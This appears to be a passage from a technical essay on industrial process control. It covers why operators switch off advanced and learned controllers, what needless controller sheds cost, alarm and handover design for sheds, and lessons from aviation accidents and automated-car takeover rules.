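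Operators also switch off controllers that are working correctly. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues describe a paper machine with two dryer sections and two moisture targets. When the second section's steam reaches its limit, MPC moves the first moisture off target so that the second can get closer to its own. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted. Forbes and colleagues write that operators may switch MPC off each time they don't understand it, possibly for the rest of the shift. At Saudi Aramco, which has over 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities, they saw clearly better use where operators had basic training and talked regularly with engineers, though they give no numbers.

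The same problem affects AI tools. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says that when nobody can explain what the system is doing, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators where the controller expects to take the process, but a policy that makes no forecast can't show them this.

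Large controllers make each of these problems worse. Ford (2009) argues in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?* that simple layered controls degrade gracefully, whereas a large MPC program is either on or off. Howard Boder, a consultant writing in The Chemical Engineer, says operators tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the faulty part.

Once a controller is off, it can stay off for reasons unrelated to the original fault. Reasons on the Braskem list include operators not knowing when they may turn it back on, and being reluctant to do so because they don't know why it went off. Showing the cause of each shed and the condition for return would help with both. Lack of funding can also keep a controller off. Ford notes that companies buy MPC from capital budgets and rarely set aside money each year for its upkeep.

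### The price of one needless shed

A nuisance shed costs roughly

b·(t_off + t_ramp) + 2d

where b is the benefit the controller brings per hour, t_off is the time in fallback, t_ramp is the equivalent time lost while the controller eases the plant back to its best operating point, and d is the cost of the disturbance from one transfer.

Aspen Technology estimates that advanced control is worth $2.5 million to $6 million a year for each major unit at Chevron, or about $285 to $685 an hour. This is a supplier's estimate and may be too high. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* reports that advanced control cut costs by just over $2.5 million a year at a whole refinery. The example below uses $400 an hour, or $3.5 million a year, and assumes that each smooth transfer costs $50. A rough transfer that put half an hour of product off specification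 could cost far more.

A needless shed costs about $270 on the example heater, where the controller returns automatically after 15 minutes of good data and a correction fades over 10 minutes. If an operator has to restart the controller and does so at the next change of a 12-hour shift, the shed lasts six hours on average and costs about $2,600. If the restart needs an engineer, a shed at six on Friday evening can last until eight on Monday morning and cost about $25,000.

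| Needless sheds while running | Return | Service factor | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | Automatic | 99.9% | $14,000 |
| One a week | At the next shift change | 96.5% | $130,000 |
| Two a day | Automatic | 98% | $190,000 |
| Two a day | At the next shift change | 63% | $1.4 million |

Two a day is about the rate at which bursts of lost messages would shed the heater's controller.

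A missed shed can cost much more. *Good Process Control Improves Plant Availability and Reliability* (2017) opens with the remark that one unplanned shutdown wipes out a year of benefits from all of a plant's advanced control. Even a shutdown that cost only this one unit's yearly benefit of $3.5 million would equal the cost of about 13,000 needless sheds with automatic return, or 1,400 with a restart at the next shift.

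### How needless sheds wear away the checks

Suppose one of the checks that trigger a shed prevents a shutdown once every five years, which makes it worth $700,000 a year, but also sheds the controller needlessly twice a day. With automatic return, the needless sheds cost $190,000 a year, so the check is still worth keeping. If the controller is restarted only at the next shift, they cost $1.4 million a year, and the plant is better off without the check. A slow return can therefore justify disabling a useful protection, although speeding up the return or fixing the check would be better.

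Widening a limit can have the same result and is harder to notice, because the check still runs and still appears in a list of active protections. For example, if an engineer doubles the 3-point band in the heater's request check to stop nuisance sheds, the outlet can reach about 366 °C, past its 360 °C limit.

The surveys count running hours, not widened limits, so nobody knows how common widening is in plants. The documented erosion comes from operators tightening limits. Boder was called in to examine a catalytic cracker's optimizer that had been off for quite a while, and found that operators had gradually clamped nearly all its limits until it had nothing left to adjust. By clamping limits, operators can neutralize a controller they distrust without switching it off, so its service factor can stay high for months.

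One response is to stop operators from changing most limits. They then switch off a badly behaved controller, which forces engineers to fix it. Darby saw a trend toward this, while Boder writes that few sites do it and that it may discourage good operators from thinking about the limits. This restriction would at least make the service factor more accurate. Kern suggests also counting the setpoint, output and mode changes operators make each hour, which would show the extra work a bad controller causes.

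### Are learned controllers switched off less?

Recent results for learned controllers mostly don't measure how often the controllers are switched off. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes an optimizer trained by reinforcement learning that, while running, raised throughput by 2% on a debutanizer, a column that removes butane and lighter gases from gasoline. Yokogawa has not published how many hours its controller spent in fallback during its four years on the butadiene column. The usable days reported for the Indiana house trial are days with enough good data, so they don't show how often the controller was on.

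A fair comparison would use the hours the process ran as the denominator, weight loops by their value, and include every installed controller, even abandoned ones. It would also match controllers by age, because a learned controller in its first year, with the supplier's engineers at hand, should do better than an MPC program whose developer left five years ago. It would count sheds caused by shared instruments and networks separately, since these would have stopped either kind of controller.

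Such a comparison also takes a long time. If MPC sheds needlessly once a month and a learned controller half as often, a plant would need to run each controller for about four years to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company with the same unit at 20 sites could do it in a few months if all the sites record the cause of each shed in the same way.

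## Do operators notice when control comes back to them?

When the heater's flow controller sheds, a label on one screen changes from RCas to Cas or Auto. The fuel stays at 55% and the outlet at 350 °C, so operators can't see the change in the process itself until something disturbs it. In the startup that Rezabek describes in Control, nobody noticed such a label. The best-known studies of why people miss mode changes were done on aircraft cockpits.

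### Mode error and mode awareness

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) distinguish mode errors from mode awareness. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. Mode awareness is a person's ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

Suppose the heater's screen has one entry box, which takes a fuel-flow setpoint in automatic and a valve position in manual. The fuel is at 55% of its range with the valve 40% open. The loop has shed to manual, and an operator who hasn't noticed types 52, meaning to cut the fuel slightly. The valve opens from 40% to 52%, the fuel rises by roughly 30%, and the outlet temperature climbs toward about 395 °C.

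A person who has lost mode awareness can also make the mistake of doing nothing. Early automated devices changed mode only when somebody switched them. Later ones also change mode when they reach a target or to protect the equipment, so people can fail to step in because they don't know they need to. After a shed, an operator who sees the furnace oxygen falling may wait for the learned controller to add air.

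Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown computerized cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft type. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures. Most pilots managed the routine tasks, but the unusual ones went badly:

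- When asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttles, which would have pushed the engines back toward takeoff power.
- Only one pilot could predict the whole sequence of mode labels during takeoff.
- On the approach, the simulator cut the radio signal that guides the descent, and the matching indications vanished from the display in front of the pilots. Some took several minutes to notice. About half didn't know how the automation would respond.
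- Pilots entered a new target but forgot to switch on a mode that would use it 11 times. Five of the six trainees accounted for nine of these.

The lost signal is the closest match to a shed. Sarter and Woods call this "cueing by absence" and doubt that it indicates faults well. A control screen has the same weakness if the only sign of a shed is that a green "AI control" lamp goes out.

Sarter and Woods did not time the pilots' detection of the lost signal, so "several minutes" is an observer's estimate. The pilots were also looking straight at the display during a short test full of unusual events. A plant operator watches many loops through a 12-hour shift and isn't expecting a test, which probably makes a changed label easier to miss. But many processes move more slowly than a landing aircraft, which leaves more time to notice.

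### When a shed should be an alarm

The main alarm standards are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, which is adapted from it. As exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* explains, both define an alarm as a sound or visual signal that notifies the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". An alert signals an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't meet that definition. A prompt signals that the operator needs to make a timely response during normal operation, and a notice requires no timely response.

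The older guide EEMUA 191 comes from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The association's short glossary entry for *Alarm* doesn't mention a timely response, but its entry for *Alert* makes much the same distinction, since it covers changes that may need assessment or action "when time allows".

Whether a shed is an alarm therefore depends on how soon the operator has to act, which depends on the fallback. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines the time available as the interval between the alarm and the moment when the operator must act to prevent the consequences.

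When the heater sheds to Auto at 12:03, nothing controls the outlet temperature. If the feed then falls by 10% at 12:10, an operator has to reconnect the temperature controller within about 205 seconds of the fall to keep the outlet below 360 °C. A high-temperature alarm set at 356 °C sounds 134 seconds after the fall, which leaves the operator 71 seconds. An alarm at the moment of the shed would leave more than ten minutes, or nearly three and a half if the feed had fallen at 12:03.

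If the same loop falls back to its temperature controller instead, the base layer handles the drop in feed and the operator has nothing urgent to do.

| Shed | What controls afterwards | Operator's first task | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater fuel, to Auto | Flow controller only | Reconnect the temperature controller within minutes | Alarm |
| Heater fuel, to cascade, far from any limit | Temperature controller | Restore learned control when convenient | Alert |
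| Heater fuel, to cascade, oxygen near its minimum | Temperature controller, with air flow held | Add air before the next disturbance | Alarm |
| Butadiene column at ENEOS Materials | Operators | Take over two valves within about 15 minutes | Alarm |
| Any loop that the operator switched off | Whatever the operator chose | None | Status display |

The third row could become an alert if the DCS automatically moved the heater to safer setpoints. When many rows are marked "alarm", improving the fallback can often save operators more work than improving the message.

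Suppliers don't all use "alert" in the same way. Rockwell Automation sorts events by whether they are expected and whether the operator must act, and defines an alert as an abnormal event that the operator only needs to know about. A shed to cascade doesn't fit this definition well, because somebody still has to restore learned control. If operators treat the message as information only, the learned controller may stay off.

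Every shed needs a status display as well as an alarm, though the display is a poor substitute for the alarm. Sarter and Woods suggest history displays, which show what the automation has done and is likely to do next. On the heater, the fuel trend could change colour at 12:03, when the source of the setpoint changed. An operator who looks at the screen at 12:15 would then see the shed and what has happened since. Sarter and Woods also suggest signalling mode changes by sound, since operators' eyes are often busy.

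### Forty loops at once

A learned controller that writes to forty loops through one network link can shed all of them in the same second. If each shed raises its own alarm, the operator gets forty. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects benchmarks from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure, per operator's console | Target | Poor |
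|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the process respond. At that pace, forty alarms would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

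The average alarm rate does not show this problem. If the link fails twice a day and there are no other alarms, eighty alarms a day average 0.56 per ten minutes, well within the target. But the worst ten minutes contain forty alarms, twice the threshold for "poor", and the console is in flood for 20 minutes a day, or 1.4% of the time. In a similar example from Emerson, the average of 16.5 alarms an hour was just under the plant's action limit of 18, although the timeline showed long periods of unacceptable performance.

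Some control systems can suppress alarms that a known event is bound to cause. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes this as temporarily removing expected alarms. For the forty loops, the logic could work as follows:

1. If more than three loops lose the supervisor within ten seconds, the DCS raises one alarm for the lost link and hides the individual shed messages.
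2. It leaves every process alarm active, including the heater's high-temperature alarm.
3. After 30 seconds, it compares each loop's actual mode with its intended fallback mode and raises a separate alarm for each loop that differs.
4. It keeps the link alarm active until writes have been on time for 15 minutes, so that a flickering link doesn't raise a new alarm each time it fails.

Suppose 38 loops go to cascade as designed, but two go to Auto because somebody removed Cas from their permitted modes. The operator gets three alarms, two of which name the loops that need attention. Without the third step, a single group alarm would make those two loops harder to notice than forty separate alarms would.

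If some loops fall back to manual control by design, the group alarm should also list them in the order in which they need attention. A loop that can wait an hour should not come before a more urgent one because its tag number is lower.

### What a good shed message contains

Alarm rationalization is the review in which a plant decides which alarms it needs. According to exida, it records the cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond for each alarm. These are a good start for a shed message, but the operator also needs to know what is in control now and how close the plant is to its limits, and both can differ from one shed to the next. For the heater that shed to Auto, the message could read:

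| Part of the message | Text |
|---|---|
| What was shed | Learned control of heater fuel, 12:03 |
| Why | No new setpoint for 3 minutes |
| What controls now | Fuel flow held at 55%. Outlet temperature is not controlled |
| Closest limit | Outlet 350 °C, limit 360 °C |
| Do first | Put the fuel controller in cascade |
| Return | On operator's request, after 15 minutes of good data |

A standard mode-change event might give only the loop's tag number and the word "Auto", which could describe a perfectly healthy loop.

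The reason given for the fallback should be what the DCS observed, such as "No new setpoint for 3 minutes", which is accurate whatever the cause. "Server failure" is a guess that could send a technician to the wrong machine when the network is at fault.

The DCS should treat the limit that a likely disturbance would break soonest as the closest. In the earlier example of a heater left close to both its temperature and oxygen limits, a colder feed would break only the oxygen limit, so the message should show oxygen for that disturbance.

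The alarm benchmarks can't show whether such messages work. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* notes that most standards and guidelines measure the load on operators, and only a small fraction consider how operators respond. It assesses messages by how informative they are and whether operators can act on them. For sheds, a plant could measure the share of messages that led to the right action in time.

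A training simulator can provide this figure before a real shed does. The instructor triggers a shed without warning during an ordinary exercise and records the time until the operator's first correct action. Half the operators could see only the mode label and the other half the full message. Sarter and Woods favour hidden events like this because stopping a simulation to ask questions shows people what to pay attention to. The test needs a fair number of operators, because even if all of a group of 20 respond in time, the true share who would miss the shed could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

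Asking operators whether they would notice is less reliable than testing them in a simulator. Sarter and Woods found more and worse problems in the simulator than pilots' answers to earlier surveys had suggested. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards.

### The shed that nobody restores

Suppose the heater sheds to cascade at 17:40, the shed is latched, and the shift changes at 18:00. The incoming operator sees the outlet at 350 °C under its temperature controller, just as it looked before the plant had a learned controller. Nothing on the process screen indicates that the learned controller is off, so the incoming operator may not know unless the outgoing operator mentions the shed.

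If each handover has a 90% chance of passing the information on, and nobody rediscovers it once it is lost, then after a week of two handovers a day there is a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) that the operator on duty still knows. At the $400 an hour assumed earlier, that week costs about $67,000.

An alarm alone doesn't ensure that operators notice they have control again. If it clears when the link recovers, the next shift never sees it. If it stays on for more than 24 hours, it becomes a stale alarm, and ISA and IEC allow fewer than five of those at a console. A few forgotten sheds can reach that limit, and operators can learn to ignore the alarm list.

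IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) has a clause on shift changes and alarm review, but places it among the rules for shelving (temporarily hiding an alarm). The standard does not cover event data or the general design of operators' screens. A plant that shows fallbacks to base-layer control only as mode labels therefore has to write its own handover rule.

The DCS can generate the handover list from every loop whose actual and normal modes differ. Each entry should give the time and cause of the shed, the condition for return and the person responsible for meeting it. Both operators go through the list together. When the condition is met, the system can prompt the operator to restore learned control. If a loop is still on the list after a full shift, the system can alert the control engineer. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers such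 messages to people other than operators.

Operators can also miss the opposite change, when the learned controller automatically takes control back. If it takes over the heater at 03:00 without a message, an operator who thinks the temperature controller is still active may lower its setpoint at 03:10 and see no response. The system should send a separate notice of the return, and the temperature controller's screen should show that its output is disconnected.

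## What do autopilots and automated cars show about handing control back to a person?

Aircraft accidents give the most detailed account of handbacks that went wrong, because flight recorders log pilots' actions second by second and investigators publish the results. Few plants publish what their operators did in the minutes after a shed. The aircraft sample is one-sided, though, because accident reports leave out the disconnections that pilots handle without trouble.

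### The altitude that nobody was holding

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were preparing to land at Miami when the green light indicating that the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and worked on the light. Six minutes later the aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 people died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) explains how the autopilot could stop holding altitude while it stayed engaged. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control column, depending on which of two computers was in use, released the altitude hold. The autopilot then held the nose at a steady angle but no longer controlled altitude. The engage lever didn't move, and no warning sounded. The only signs were that a light went out and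 the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels.

The flight recorder registered a slight jolt 288 seconds before impact. The NTSB thinks the captain may have leaned on the column while turning to speak to the flight engineer. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and 30 seconds passed before a pilot corrected the descent, but he did not restore the altitude hold. With 160 seconds left, one of the pilots began to reduce engine power, probably to slow down, and the aircraft started to descend again. At 94 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, a half-second chime sounded and nobody reacted. The first officer did not remark on the altitude until seven seconds before impact.

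After a shed to Auto, the example heater is in the same state. Its flow controller still controls the fuel, but nothing controls the outlet temperature, just as the autopilot still controlled the nose angle but nothing controlled the altitude. The cut in engine power, like a fall in feed to the heater, was a routine change that the missing outer loop would have corrected.

Two other findings apply to plants. The autopilot was still steering to the compass heading the crew had selected, so part of it was visibly working. Eastern required its pilots to use the autopilot's full command modes, so they had little experience of the mode it dropped into, and the crew didn't know how light a push would change the flight path. Operators who never use a fallback mode in normal service will be just as unfamiliar with it when a shed puts them there.

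### Corrections left behind by the automation

Output tracking passes the correction stored in one controller's integral to the next controller. No such mechanism passes it to a person who takes over, and two accidents show what happens to the correction in that case.

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outermost engine on the right wing of the Boeing 747 lost power. The other engines then pushed the aircraft into a right turn. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the panels on the wings that roll the aircraft, so it turned the control wheel to the left. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the sequence:

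| Time after the engine flamed out | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 28 seconds | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 61 seconds | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 76 seconds | At the limit | Level |
| 111 seconds | 22° left | 23° right |
| 128 seconds | 20° left, then released | 64° right |

For the first minute the aircraft's attitude looked normal because the autopilot kept increasing its correction. The captain was watching the falling airspeed, and pilots do not regularly check the wheel. At 128 seconds the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, which removed the whole correction when the aircraft needed more of it. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Two of the 274 people on board were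 seriously injured.

The wheel angle acted as the integral term in this case. The captain was not holding the wheel when the autopilot released it, so manual flight began with that term at zero. The captain's training manual had a procedure that avoids this kind of bump, in which the pilot trims the rudder until the wheel is nearly level, holds the wheel firmly, and only then disconnects the autopilot. The rudder then supplies most of the correction, so little is lost when the autopilot releases the wheel.

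The NTSB found that the captain's preoccupation with the engine was the probable cause and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, but those crews restored it and landed normally. So the masking was dangerous only when the crew was also distracted.

Plants can easily apply this lesson by raising an alert on the controller's output as well as on the controlled value. An alert at 20° of wheel would have sounded 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, when the wings were still almost level. On the heater, a learned controller may hold the outlet at 350 °C by raising the fuel from 55% toward its maximum as the fuel gas loses heating value. The temperature trend looks normal until the fuel reaches its maximum, and if the operator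 takes over only then, the process is already out of control.

The second accident resembles a stale integral even more closely. On an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick moves small surfaces on the tail for quick corrections. An automatic trim system then slowly moves the whole horizontal tailplane until the small surfaces can return to neutral. The sidestick acts much like the proportional term and the trim like the integral term.

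On 27 November 2008, pilots from XL Airways Germany were testing an A320's low-speed protections off the French coast before returning it to its owner. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation, water had frozen in two of the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the airflow, so the protections could not activate. The captain pulled the sidestick fully back and waited for the protections to activate. As the aircraft slowed to 99 knots, the trim moved the tailplane all the way to its nose-up stop.

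When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. In the violent movements that followed, the flight computers treated disagreement between airspeed readings as a failure of all three air data computers. They reverted to their simplest control mode, and automatic trim stopped, leaving the tailplane fully nose-up. The extra thrust raised the nose further. Even with the sidestick fully forward, the captain could not overcome both effects. All seven people on board died.

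In the PI equation u = K·e + I, the integral term I froze at one extreme and K·e was too limited to cancel it. The same would happen if the heater's operator could adjust the fuel by only 15 points either way from a bias that the last controller left at 80%. The lowest possible setting would be 65%, and the outlet would still head for about 377 °C. To avoid that, a manual station has to start from the output in use and let the operator change the bias as well.

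The pilots' displays gave an accurate and specific instruction, "USE MAN PITCH TRIM". Following it would have helped, but the captain never used the manual trim. Only 62 seconds passed between the first stall warning and the end of the recording. The crew had also started the test at about 4,000 feet, although the manufacturer's manual required at least 10,000. Even a good shed message therefore has to leave the operator enough time to act. The French investigators recommended a safety study of how crews learn that a flight control system has changed its own mode.

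### Handing over at the hardest moment

A monitor that disconnects the automation when something looks wrong tends to act when control is most difficult. The autopilot of the ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, disconnected if the ailerons (the hinged panels that roll the aircraft) moved faster than 3.6° per second, which was a reasonable sign of a fault.

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184 was circling in freezing drizzle over Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. A ridge of ice had formed on its wings behind the de-icing strips. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the disturbed airflow pulled the ailerons to 13.4°, close to their limit of 14°, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled to 77° within seconds, and the recording ends about 24 seconds after the disconnection. All 68 people on board died.

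Holding the wings level at that moment took 60 pounds of force on the control wheel. In findings revised in 2002, the NTSB noted that this was within the certification rules, but concluded that such a force arriving without warning or training would most likely have prevented a timely recovery. The French investigation bureau, BEA, disagreed about responsibility. It argued that the airline and its crews had already received warnings that the autopilot might disconnect itself in icing outside the conditions the certification rules covered, and that the crew's failure to leave the icing led directly to the accident.

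On either view, a handback would have been more useful earlier. The crew had been in the holding pattern for about half an hour, and one pilot had mentioned ice nine minutes before the upset. The NTSB thought the crew would probably have left the hold if they had been able to see the ice ridge forming. For a plant, this favours shedding to base-layer control on conditions such as inputs far from the training data, rather than waiting until a limit is broken. By then, nobody may be able to recover the process.

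Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, had a fault that removed several functions together. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the sequence began when airspeed readings briefly disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The Airbus A330's flight control system rejected the readings. The autopilot and automatic throttle then disengaged, and the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer protections, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's separate account of the investigation.

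The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected while the captain was resting. The two copilots had to control height and speed by hand, without reliable airspeed readings and in an aircraft that had become less forgiving. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained to fly manually at high altitude, and the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally less than a minute after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

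Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives fixed nose angles and power settings to use until the readings return. These values serve the pilot as stored fallback setpoints serve a control system. A control system could apply such settings automatically, and in a plant it usually should.

The automatic trim kept working this time. It followed the flying pilot's nose-up inputs and moved the tailplane from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and the tailplane stayed there. Output tracking has the same weakness, because it copies the live output even when that output is wrong.

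### What a takeover request adds

In these accidents, the automation released control with no advance notice, or the crew released it without knowing how much it was correcting. Rules for automated cars try to prevent this by making the car keep driving while it calls for the driver. The main example is UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments later raised the limit to 130 km/h. It covers systems that let drivers stop watching the road, and the handback works like this:

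1. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and goes on steering and braking.
2. The driver takes the wheel. The system hands over once it has also confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of gaze. The driver can override it at any time.
3. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It slows at no more than 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on, and stops if the driver still hasn't taken over.

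At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and stopping at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The regulation allows the manoeuvre to begin immediately after a severe failure.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found across 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover time usually means the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, so it doesn't measure whether that action was a good one.

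Ten seconds is short compared with the time drivers need to steady their steering. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that this took about 35 to 40 seconds in a driving simulator after the automation switched off. *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally drove worse, so a quick response can be a sign of a rushed handback. The volunteers in both simulator studies knew that something would happen, so their times are probably better than those of an ordinary driver on a long trip.

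The ten-second rule doesn't cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, because the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot released control less than one second before the first impact. Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact.

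The finding shows that a release so late can't count as a handback, but not that it caused the crashes, since the cars were already about to hit something. A log that recorded only whether Autopilot was on at impact would have missed many of these crashes. NHTSA's crash reporting order therefore covers crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds.

A plant needs a similar but longer window. Suppose the learned controller drives the heater to 359 °C and then sheds, and the outlet passes 360 °C a minute later under the temperature controller. Anyone who checks only which mode was active during the excursion will blame the wrong controller. The window should last at least as long as the process takes to settle, about 15 minutes for the heater.

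### When the safe action is to stop

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its last resort is to stop, sometimes after a request to remote staff. This is usually safe for one car. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco blacked out about 130,000 homes and businesses and many traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service.

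Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the situation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but the blackout caused a sudden rise in requests, so answers were delayed and cars waited in the road. The fallback to remote staff, which worked for individual cars, failed when many cars needed it at once.

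Suppose 500 cars each need one answer an hour from a person, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Five people can keep up, because the work fills a little over four people's time. If a blackout raises the need to six answers an hour for each moving car, keeping the whole fleet moving takes 25 people. Five people can answer only enough requests to keep 100 cars moving, so the queue grows until about 400 cars are standing still.

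Plants have a similar problem when many units share a supervisor. Cutting one heater to minimum flame is a reasonable last resort, but if the same network fault cuts ten at once, it could upset every unit that depends on them for hot feed. The rooftop solar scheme in South Australia avoids the equivalent problem by using a ramp and tapering its stored limits.

### Seconds, minutes and forty loops

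The times in the car experiments don't apply to a process plant, where an operator on a large console isn't holding a wheel, has other loops to watch and usually has longer to act. But the table shows that extra minutes don't guarantee a successful handback.

| Handback | Time available | What the person had to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | 288 seconds from the release to impact | Restore altitude hold |
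| XL Airways A320 | 62 seconds from the stall warning to the end of the recording | Trim the nose down by hand |
| Air France 447 | Under a minute before the aircraft left its normal range | Set a known nose angle and power |
| Car under Regulation 157 | Normally at least 10 seconds | Look at the road and steer |
| Example heater, shed to Auto, feed falls by 10% | About 205 seconds | Reconnect the temperature controller |
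| Butadiene column at ENEOS Materials | About 15 minutes | Adjust two valves |

The Eastern crew had more time than the heater's operator would have, but they didn't use it because nobody knew there was anything to do. Sarter and Woods later studied this loss of mode awareness in simulators.

The larger difference is that a plant usually has a base layer. When the A320's automatic trim stopped, no other controller could take over the trimming. When the heater's learned controller stops, a temperature controller can take over with a sensible output already loaded, and the operator can learn about it afterwards. Designers should therefore hand a person only the tasks that no control loop can do. Aviation accidents are a good guide to a shed to Auto or manual, but not to a shed to cascade.

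When a shed can be foreseen, plants could use the overlap in the car regulation. Suppose the learned controller's training covers feed rates down to 80% of normal, and the feed is falling by 1% a minute. A takeover request at 90% gives the operator ten minutes to accept while the controller is still within its training range. If nobody accepts by 80%, the DCS goes to its fallback. This can't help after a crash or a lost link, because the controller can't keep working while it waits. Those faults still need a fallback that works without an operator.

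Pressing "acknowledge" on the request, like touching the wheel in an automated car, silences the signal but doesn't show that the operator understands what to do. The DCS can require a more specific action, such as selecting the new mode and confirming the setpoint, before it records the operator as being in control. Simulator exercises should measure the time until the process is steady, as Merat and colleagues did with steering, rather than the time until the operator's first action.

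Two or three pilots attend to one aircraft, and a driver to one car, but one operator may receive dozens of loops at once. If it takes two minutes to read the message, open the right screen and reconnect a loop, the heater's 205 seconds are enough for one loop but not two. In any group of loops that shares a supervisor, each loop beyond the number that one operator can reconnect in time needs an automatic fallback.
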